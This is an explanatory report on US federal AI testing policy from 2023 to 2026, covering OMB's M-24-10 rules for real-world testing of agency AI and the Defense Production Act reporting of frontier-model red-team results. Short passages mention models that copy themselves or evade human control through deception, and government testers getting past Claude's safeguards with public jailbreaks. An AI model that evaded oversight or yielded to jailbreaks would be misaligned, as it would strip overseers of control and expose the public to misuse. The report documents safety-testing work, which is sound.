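# Testing Federal Agency AI in Real Use and Reporting Red-Team Results for Frontier Models: US Federal Policy, 2023 to 2026

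## Two testing duties from one executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which led to two US federal duties related to testing artificial intelligence (AI). He told federal agencies to manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and this duty grew into a requirement to show that such AI works where the agency will use it. He also told the Commerce Department to collect safety information from the companies that build the most powerful AI models, including the results of red-teaming, which is adversarial testing for flaws and dangerous capabilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the developer duty, but the agency duty continued in a rewritten form.

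Two systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs illustrate the agency duty. One assesses veterans' risk of suicide, and the other, the Care Assessment Needs score, sorts patients by health risk (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). The score comes from logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method, but the rules for agencies make no exception for simple systems. The department must show that a tool like this works on its own patients and when used by its own staff. A vendor's accuracy figures from another health system would not establish this, because the patients, the records and how nurses respond to a high score may differ there.

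A company training a large general-purpose model had a different duty. It had to tell the government whether the model could help a person without expert training make a biological weapon, or find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The answer concerns the model itself, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose.

### What each legal instrument can compel

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can require a department head to write guidance or retire a piece of software, but it cannot impose a duty on a private company unless the president is using a power that Congress has granted in a statute. The closing section of Biden's order also says that it creates no right a person could enforce in court against the government, so a veteran could not sue under the order because a hospital had skipped a test.

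Biden reached the agencies through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the government's internal operations. OMB does much of this work by memorandum. Friedler and Selbst call its AI memoranda "intermediate instruments," specific enough for an agency to follow and general enough to cover both a suicide-risk model and a program that detects invasive bullfrogs. In the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, OMB director Shalanda Young required agencies to carry out a set of minimum practices, including testing, or stop using the AI.

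One commenter on the draft doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had the legal power to make an agency stop. OMB's response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cites two statutes, the AI in Government Act, passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, passed two years later, along with OMB's much older authority over how agencies manage information technology. Biden's order left out the independent regulatory agencies, which work at some distance from the White House, but M-24-10 covers them because the statutes do. Both statutes also require OMB to update its guidance periodically, so it would have had to issue some AI memo to agencies even if Biden had never signed the order.

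The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was less definite about what would happen to an agency that did not comply. Commenters asked it to tie budget approvals to compliance, but OMB staff replied that they had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that penalty in advance. The memo, M-24-10, also does not bind vendors. An agency that buys its AI can ask the seller for documents or test results, and can write such terms into a contract, but the memo describes the seller's help as voluntary.

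For the companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the act's three parts. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic.

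Biden's order cites the act without naming a provision. Within days, the law firm Covington identified section 705 as the most relevant. That section lets the president require reports and records from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information the company provides unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks that information faces the same penalties.

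How well this power suited its new purpose was debatable. Section 705 covers information that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Defense Production Act, and since 2003 it has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Testing whether a chatbot gives useful advice on pathogens is quite different from studying industrial capacity. Biden's order connects the two by presenting the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. By that reasoning, an unsafe model is a defect in the country's industrial base. The act also lets the president decide whether to demand information, and no statute required a later president to keep doing so.

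The same act can support much heavier demands on AI companies. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Lawfare described the threat as apparently dropped by the end of that week. Most of the act's powers were set to expire on September 30, 2026, though the text of section 705 extends the power to demand information for two more years. After that date, in October 2026, the administration planned to use the act's funding to raise refinery output, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

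### Where the duties came from

The agency duty followed almost three years of federal policy. *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump issued that December, set nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI. One required each application to be accurate, reliable and effective, and limited agencies to the kind of use for which the AI was trained. Agencies had to test their applications regularly against the principles and list their AI uses in an annual inventory. Within 120 days of completing an inventory, they had to draw up plans to correct or retire any non-compliant application. They only had to "strive" to carry out those plans within 180 days, as far as existing resources allowed.

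The idea that an agency should fix faulty AI or stop using it dates from the first Trump administration. But the 2020 order did not describe the conditions for testing or the evidence testing should produce, and it did not require a reviewer from outside the project.

Congress gave that work to OMB in the same month through the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to issue guidance to agencies, including on how to reduce bias and "any unintended consequences" of their AI. Two years later, OMB had not issued a memo, and Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act. According to Friedler and Selbst, that act essentially repeated the instruction and added that OMB should draw on the principles of Executive Order 13960. Biden's order was the third instruction to write the guidance, and it gave OMB 150 days. OMB published a draft two days after the signing and the final memo on March 28,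 2024, the last day of the period.

Friedler and Selbst trace the memo's content to another source, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that drew on about a decade of research and advocacy on how AI can harm civil rights. Friedler helped write the *Blueprint* and contributed to M-24-10, so this is partly a participant's account. But the text of the order supports it, because Biden named the *Blueprint* as a source of the practices he wanted from agencies, along with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

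The developer duty had much less precedent. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to develop AI in a safe, secure and transparent way. Roll Call's report on the signing of the order, *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No statute covered the testing of their models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework in September 2023 under which a new agency would register and license developers of generative AI, and Senate leaders were holding briefings, but Congress had passed nothing. The Defense Production Act gave the White House a way to act without waiting for a new law.

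### How the order divided the work

The agency duty comes from Section 10.1 of Executive Order 14110, in which Biden directed OMB to set minimum practices for agencies to follow wherever their AI affects people's rights or safety. His list includes consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for discrimination, monitoring AI once it is in use, and giving people a human review of adverse decisions. In M-24-10, OMB added a test under realistic conditions before the AI goes into use, which became the core of the agency duty. Section 10.1 excludes AI that is part of a national security system, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

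Section 4.2 sets out the developers' duty. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models. The requirement applied only above a certain threshold of computing power. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the training process, and who held the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. They also had to cover the model's performance in red-team tests and what the company had done to improve the results.

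The order told companies to report the results of tests based on NIST guidance, but it gave NIST 270 days to write that guidance. Until the guidance appeared, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had conducted on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. This interim wording supports only a duty to report, so a company that had not tested for one of these subjects had no results to send. Covington, however, summarized the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting.

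Biden's executive order defines AI red-teaming broadly, as any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developer. Usually a dedicated team uses adversarial methods to try to make the system misbehave. The flaws may include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the risk of misuse, so the definition covers far more than the four subjects of the interim reports. Section 10.1 also asked OMB for recommendations to agencies on external testing of generative AI, including red-teaming. Those recommendations were only advice, and the agencies' binding duty took a different form.

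A dual-use foundation model, under the order, is a model that meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from raw material without labels written by people;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

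Biden gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The definition also covers models whose developers have added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. A company could not argue that its model falls outside the order because its chatbot refuses questions about nerve agents. The definition's wording about easy modification supports the same reading, since a user who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

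The table sets the duties side by side, with the agency column as M-24-10 filled it in.

| | Agency duty (section 10.1 and M-24-10) | Developer duty (section 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The agency that uses the AI; a reviewer outside the development team checks the results | The company that develops the model |
| What is tested | One particular use, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones | The model and its capabilities, apart from any particular use |
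| For which harm | Harm to the rights or safety of people the use affects | Serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| Who sees the result | The agency's own reviewers, and OMB if it asks; the public sees an inventory entry | The federal government, in confidence if the company asks |
| What follows from failure | The agency must not use the AI unless it has a waiver or an extension | Nothing automatic after a bad result; a fine or prison for willfully failing to report |

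The two duties also differ in what counts as failing, which the last row does not show. An agency fails if its tests do not show that the AI delivers the expected benefit and that its risks are sufficiently controlled. It then may not use the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver or OMB grants more time. Biden's order set no failing score for a developer's model, and section 4.2 did not require companies to hold any model back. A developer met its obligation by reporting its results completely and on time, even if they were alarming. The criminal penalty was for failing to report. A bad test had far heavier consequences for an agency, but the officials who had to impose them worked for the agency that wanted to use the AI.

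## Red-team reports to the Commerce Department, October 2023 to January 2025

In section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110, Biden listed three items that companies developing dual-use foundation models had to report "on an ongoing basis."

Under Item A, which covered training, a company had to describe its current and planned work on such models, along with the physical and cyber protections that kept the training process intact "against sophisticated threats." These protections matter because an intruder who can alter the training data or code may be able to plant behavior that ordinary tests of the finished model would miss. Because the item included planned work, the government could learn about a model before it was built.

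Item B covers who owns the model weights, who holds them, and how the company protects them. Someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards, so a red-team result obtained with the safeguards in place is a poor guide to what the thief could do with the model.

Item C covers the results of red-team tests and a description of what the company did about them. A company might find that its model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen, train the model to refuse, and test it again. The order does not specify whether the company had to report its scores from before the fix, after it, or both, although only the earlier scores would show what the model can do without safeguards.

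Until NIST issued its testing guidance, item C covered any results on four interim subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list is narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control. Biden did not define influence on real or virtual events, which could cover a model that operates factory equipment, buys things online, or spreads propaganda.

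Section 4.2 required companies only to disclose information, not to meet a safety standard before release, but officials sometimes described it as stricter. In January 2024, Carrier Management (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar."

### Which models counted

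Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations used in training, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers usually train these models with far less computing power than they use for chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed most of them.

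A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that collected the developers' reports, also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations in its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

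Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how high the general threshold was. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest models whose weights anyone could download, but its training compute was 38% of the reporting threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold with a model of the same size.

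Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just large enough to report could train a model just large enough to report in a matter of weeks. At its maximum speed, it would perform the 10^26 operations that set the model threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40% of it the same training run would take about a month.

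BIS wrote in September 2024 that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," citing data from the research group Epoch AI. The reporting duty therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models. The words "intent to develop" mattered because a company whose existing models all fell below the threshold still had to report if it was planning one above it.

### The survey and the proposed rule

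On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results."

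The order called for continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule that would have made the reporting regular. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot. It also said the new reports would be vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability," but the proposed rule contained no such standards.

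The proposed procedure began with a short notice by email. BIS would then send the company detailed questions.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs or clusters planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS points out the gap |
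| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after the last notice of activity |

The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included universities and research centers, though few of them could afford a training run of this size. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies," and that responding would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person.

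BIS's proposed rule added a fourth topic for questions to the order's three, "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Federal Register notice presents this topic as part of section 4.2(a)(i), which has only the original three. BIS also dropped the order's requirement that red-team tests follow NIST guidance and asked for results from "relevant" tests instead. It proposed a separate survey for biological models. For clusters, it proposed to raise the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and to drop the order's condition that all the machines be in one data center.

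The quarterly schedule would not have guaranteed that BIS saw test results before a company released its model. Suppose a company planned to start a large training run in June. It would notify BIS by April 15 and answer the first questions in May, before there was anything to test. Suppose it then finished training in August, tested the model in September and released it at the start of October. Its next notice would be due on October 15, and it would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The company could meet every deadline and BIS could still learn of a dangerous result more than a month after release.

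Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, raised a similar concern in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024). Chaudhry called the rule a promising first step but asked BIS to require companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery. Chaudhry argued that important developments can happen within days and so fall between quarterly reports. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

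### What is publicly known of the answers

Companies answered the survey. For the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that developers had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The department said the same about the red-team results and training plans.

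Neither statement includes the names or number of the companies that answered, the models they had tested, or any results. The government also did not disclose whether any result had alarmed officials or led them to act. It withheld these details because BIS had promised, under the Defense Production Act, to treat everything companies submitted as confidential. BIS also considered the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

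It is also unclear which models the results covered. If virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, companies were required to report on few released models. The results may have come from models still in development, or from smaller models that companies included voluntarily or because the survey asked about them. Without the survey's questions, outsiders cannot tell whether the government received tests of the most advanced models of 2024 or mainly plans for those of 2025.

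In November 2023, before BIS sent out the survey, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation requested records on how the government was carrying out the order. In January 2024 it sued the Commerce Department and NIST under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records (*AFPF v. Dept of Commerce*, 2024). The act's confidentiality rule would make companies' survey answers much harder to obtain than internal planning documents.

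### NIST's guidance and the AI Safety Institute's own tests

NIST had until late July 2024 to write its red-teaming guidance. That month the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST and the Trump administration later renamed, published a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to estimate how people might misuse a model before training it, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterward. The guidance was voluntary, let each developer decide how much risk was acceptable, and did not prescribe a common set of tests.

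The institute published a revised draft in January 2025 but had not finished the guidance when Trump took office. The reporting duty was therefore never tied to a settled testing standard. When BIS explained in September 2024 what it hoped to learn from red-team results, it still named the four subjects on the order's interim list. If one company had tested its model on biological weapons with a week of multiple-choice questions and another had spent months working with virologists, BIS would have had no common scale for comparing their results.

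The institute also began to test models itself. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That October the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact for such testing. Its unclassified tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk, and the White House reported that the department had already tested models for this. Developers could decline any of this testing without penalty.

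The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them in late 2024. The testers asked the models questions, gave them tasks to complete with software tools, and had experts probe them by hand. They assessed the models' knowledge of biology, cyber skills, and ability to write software and help develop AI. They also ran many of the same tests on models that were already public, because a new model adds less danger if people can get the same help elsewhere.

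The new models did about as well as the older ones on many tasks and better on some. OpenAI's o1 solved more of the cyber challenges, largely because it was stronger on those involving cryptography. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards. In most cases the American testers got past them with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. Both institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against reading them as a judgment that a model was safe.

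An outsider can learn far more from these published reports, though brief, than from the answers to the mandatory survey. The reports describe the methods, name the models and include an unfavorable result. A government team ran the tests, so the results did not depend on the company's account of its own work. But the institute could run such tests only if the company agreed, and only in the time the company allowed before release.

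### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The proposed rule drew objections to its legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS to withdraw it, calling it an abuse of the Defense Production Act (Americans for Prosperity, October 2024). *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, set out the legal case against section 4.2 in detail.

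Mehra conceded that the act's wording on gathering information is broad. But the president may demand information only to enforce or administer the act, whose purpose is to secure the goods and services that national defense needs. Past presidents used the act for physical shortages and production: metals during the Korean War, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the 1970s, and ventilators during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and in Mehra's view the reports would serve mainly to prepare future regulation, which Congress had not authorized.

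Mehra also suggested that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch takes a step of great economic or political significance. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year makes great economic significance difficult to argue, because even at $500 an hour, the paperwork would cost the whole industry $2.5 million a year. Mehra had no cost figures, but also counted the possible cost of delays to new products, which BIS's estimate leaves out.

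BIS answered the broader objection in the Federal Register notice. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many American companies can supply advanced models and whether those models are reliable enough for military use. BIS said the government also needs to know whether an enemy could use the models to make weapons, because it might then have to invest in defenses. BIS routinely conducts surveys of this kind. The law firm Skadden (2024) pointed out that the bureau already has authority under the act to survey industry, and BIS used the same section 705 for a survey on the use of older types of Chinese-made chips in American supply chains. The AI rule differed in requiring quarterly reports with no end date.

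Mehra quotes Biden's concerns about discrimination, displaced workers and the labeling of AI content to show that he was pursuing general social goals. This part of Mehra's case is weaker than it looks, because those passages come from the opening sections of the order. Section 4.2 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the security of model weights. These subjects are much closer to the act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

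It is harder to see what BIS would do with a bad result. The act lets the president place priority orders and pay for production, but neither would do much about a model that gives good advice on pathogens. BIS said it might invest in countermeasures, which is possible but sounds like a justification written to fit the statute. Mehra accepted that a narrower order, requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, could probably survive in court. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the power to demand reports than about Biden's reasons for using it. No court had ruled on the matter when Trump revoked the order.

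### Whether computing power is a good measure of danger

A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, as Chaudhry noted, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year. The threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes computation after training. OpenAI's o1 got better answers partly by working through a problem at length before responding, and none of that work counts toward the total.

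The same threshold can apply to harmless models. BIS's proposed rule would have required a notice for "any AI model training run" above the limit, even for an enormous model that predicts the weather. The order counts the computing power used to train a model, while the proposed rule counts the amount used in a training run. BIS did not make clear whether a company that trained a model in several stages, each below the limit, would have to count them together.

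The advantage of using computing power is that a company can calculate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and BIS could check the figure against the cluster the company used. Nobody can measure how well a model would help with a biological weapon until the model exists. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would leave the government dependent on the same tests it wanted to see. Crossing the threshold meant that a company had to answer questions, not that its model was considered dangerous, so a company with a harmless model would lose some staff time.

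This defense works only if someone keeps the threshold up to date. Biden told the Commerce Department to revise the thresholds regularly, and BIS promised to do so. However, the BIS notice in the Federal Register discusses updates mainly as a way to limit how many companies the rule would cover as the technology spread. That points toward raising the threshold, whereas Chaudhry's point about efficiency is a reason to lower it. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips so it could find companies that failed to report.

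### Whether developers should choose their own tests

The duty's greatest weakness was that it depended on which tests a company chose to run. A company without results had nothing to report, so the order gave companies a reason to test less, though other pressures, such as the voluntary commitments of July 2023 and the fear of a public failure, encouraged testing.

The choice of testers also affects the results. Chaudhry warned that tests by people without expertise in biology or chemistry could give a false sense of security, and that testers who work for the developer or stand to profit from a release may be biased. Chaudhry proposed that BIS receive an anonymous profile of each tester, listing their field, experience and financial ties. BIS would then know whether a reassuring result came from, for example, a virologist or a software engineer.

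Chaudhry also asked for the raw data, because companies usually report averages and may discard unusual results, which can matter most in cases of serious misuse. For example, a model might give a useful answer to a dangerous question once in every 100 attempts. The company could accurately report a failure rate of 1%, but a person who asked 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one useful answer, if the attempts were independent.

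Others wanted input from people outside the company's management. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS to involve independent evaluators and to let individual employees and third parties report voluntarily. Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for employees, who are likely to be the first to see a dangerous ability and may disagree with how their employer describes it to the government.

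Even without these changes, BIS could have asked about more than the listed topics, including who ran a test and how, and section 705 allowed it to inspect records and take sworn testimony. These powers would have helped most where a company had hidden something. They could not reveal results that nobody had tested for, because neither the order nor the proposed rule let BIS require a company to run a particular test. The AI Safety Institute could look for such results itself, but only with the developer's consent.

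## The March 2024 rules for testing AI used by agencies

OMB director Shalanda Young's memo, M-24-10, required agencies to stop using untested AI that affected people's rights or safety. Developers who skipped a test did not have to stop. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to complete the memo's minimum practices, including the real-world test.

### Which uses the memo covered

The memo sorted uses of AI rather than AI systems, because the risk of using the same software depends on the task. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave the example of a text-summarizing tool, which needs very different testing for condensing news articles than for reviewing veterans' benefits applications. For that reason, OMB rejected a proposal to build the AI rules into FedRAMP, the program that gives cloud services a standard security assessment for agencies to rely on.

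A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, including protection from discrimination and unlawful surveillance;
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs;
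- access to critical government services, such as health care, public housing and transportation.

An AI use was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

Young did not define "a principal basis," and many real cases are unclear. A caseworker who reads an AI risk score along with a file and an interview may not know how much the score mattered. To settle the common cases, Young attached two lists of 14 purposes each that agencies had to presume were covered. The safety list includes controlling dams and electrical grids, driving vehicles, detecting weapons, and deciding whether to summon first responders. The rights list includes identifying criminal suspects, detecting gunshots,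 assessing the risk posed by immigrants, screening tenants, catching students who cheat, and detecting fraud against government services. Medical diagnosis and suicide-risk assessment appear on both lists.

The lists required less influence over an outcome than the definitions did. They applied wherever AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so a score that influenced a caseworker's decision without determining it could be on the list but not meet the definition. The agency's chief AI officer could then exempt the use by making a formal finding.

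Commenters had asked for other designs. Some wanted a complete list of covered uses, others wanted risk levels like those in the European Union's AI Act, and others wanted bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB answered that no list could cover every agency's mission, and it did not ban any uses. Emotion detection is on the rights list, so an agency that wanted such a system had to show that the system worked.

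The memo's definition of AI excluded software that only follows rules written by people. An agency had to test a simple statistical model trained on past claims, but not a filter that holds every claim above $10,000, even if it delayed many honest people.

M-24-10 also did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices for all their AI, although OMB encouraged them to follow the practices. The Defense Department had no blanket exemption, so a diagnostic tool in a military hospital would normally have needed the same tests as one in a veterans' hospital. However, the department only had to publish totals for its AI uses, not an entry for each one.

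Some commenters feared that an agency could exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by citing a minor national security purpose. They asked OMB to cover systems that serve both purposes. OMB replied that Biden's order required it to leave out national security systems, and that federal law limits which systems qualify. It did not add a rule for these mixed-use systems.

### The testing clause

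Section 5(c)(iv)(B) of the memo, a single paragraph, required enough testing to ensure that the AI, and any components that rely on it, would work in "its intended real-world context." Components need testing because the AI's errors can spread to them. For example, if a fraud score triggers an automatic letter suspending someone's payments, testing only the score would miss mistakes in the letter.

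The memo set no sample size, measure of accuracy or passing score. Friedler and Selbst attribute this to the rule's breadth. Agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, and OMB's one technical office could not oversee them all or supply the expertise to judge, for example, a medical device. OMB therefore required steps whose completion it could check. It left agencies to set the standard of performance, following best practices in their fields where these existed.

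Test conditions were supposed to "mirror as closely as possible" those of actual use. For a benefits agency, this would mean testing the AI on real applications, including blank fields and typing errors, with ordinary caseworkers handling their usual workload. The test would also need a realistic share of the cases the AI is meant to detect, because that share can change the result more than flaws in the software.

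Agencies also had to take account of feedback from the people who operate the AI, those who review its output, other employees, and customers. An accurate score can still do harm if staff misread it, or do no good if they ignore it. In Young's draft of November 2023, these customers were those "who impact the system's outcomes." The final memo changed this to include people affected by the outcomes, such as a claimant who has lost a benefit.

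The test results then had to show that the AI would achieve its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. The burden of proof was on the agency, so an inconclusive test counted against using the AI. Under this clause, an agency without this proof "should not use the AI," which is softer than "must not." But the memo generally required agencies to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. A separate practice also required an agency to stop if the risks exceeded the level it considered acceptable and it could not reduce them.

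Many agencies buy AI from vendors that keep the model, the code and the training data secret. The draft did not address this problem. The final memo required these agencies to test the AI from the outside, for example by sending it queries and studying the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

To learn anything from queries, the agency needs cases with known right answers, which someone has to establish. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust the vendor's report, and the vendor has the test data. The vendor could train the next version on that data, and that version would then do well on the test without being any better at the job. In its purchasing advice, the memo told agencies to ensure, "as appropriate," that vendors do not train their systems on the test data.

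Finally, the clause encouraged agencies to finish with a pilot or limited release, closely monitored, before using the AI more widely.

### A worked example: flagging fraudulent claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI tool that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. Fraud detection is on the rights list, so the agency has to test the tool. Three measures describe its performance:

- sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that it flags;
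- specificity, the share of honest claims that it leaves alone;
- precision, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent.

The vendor reports 95% sensitivity, specificity and precision from a test on 10,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. At the agency, only 1% of claims are fraudulent. The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity there, but its precision falls to about 16%.

| | Vendor's test set | The agency's claims |
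|---|---|---|
| Total claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 5,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Honest claims flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | about 16% |

The agency has 9,900 honest claims, and 5% of them is 495, more than five times the number of frauds the tool catches. About 84% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent:

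precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Precision depends on *p*, which is a property of the agency's claimants and cannot be determined from the software. To reach even 50% precision at this agency with the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99%.

The vendor could have reached its figure honestly. A test set with many frauds is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, because a random sample of 1,000 real claims would contain only about 10 frauds, and missing one more of them would lower the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. The agency could use the vendor's method and then apply the formula with its own fraud rate. But it could not treat the 95% precision as a forecast if test conditions were to mirror actual use.

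A tool with 16% precision can still be useful. If the agency picked 590 claims at random, it would expect to find about six frauds, and the tool finds 95 in the same number. Whether this is good enough depends on what the agency does with each flag. If a caseworker does a ten-minute check, the tool probably saves work. If the agency stops payment until the claimant proves their innocence, 495 honest people lose income. Testing only the tool's output would not reveal this difference, which is why the memo's testing rules covered the whole setting of use.

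### How the test fitted with the other practices

Before the test, the agency had to write an AI impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefit, risks, and data quality. It had to support the expected benefit with specific measures, such as money saved or shorter waits, or with a qualitative analysis where numbers were not feasible. The assessment provided a standard for judging the test results. If the fraud tool's stated benefit was to cut losses, for example, the agency had to show that the tool caught costly frauds, not just that it scored well on accuracy.

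In the assessment, agencies also had to consider whether the data suited the task. A footnote in the memo says that the quantity an AI learns to predict should be reliably measurable and adequately represent the outcome the agency cares about. Agencies know only about the fraud they caught. A tool trained on past denials would learn to predict denials, including mistaken ones, and a test that used the same records would count its repeated mistakes as correct.

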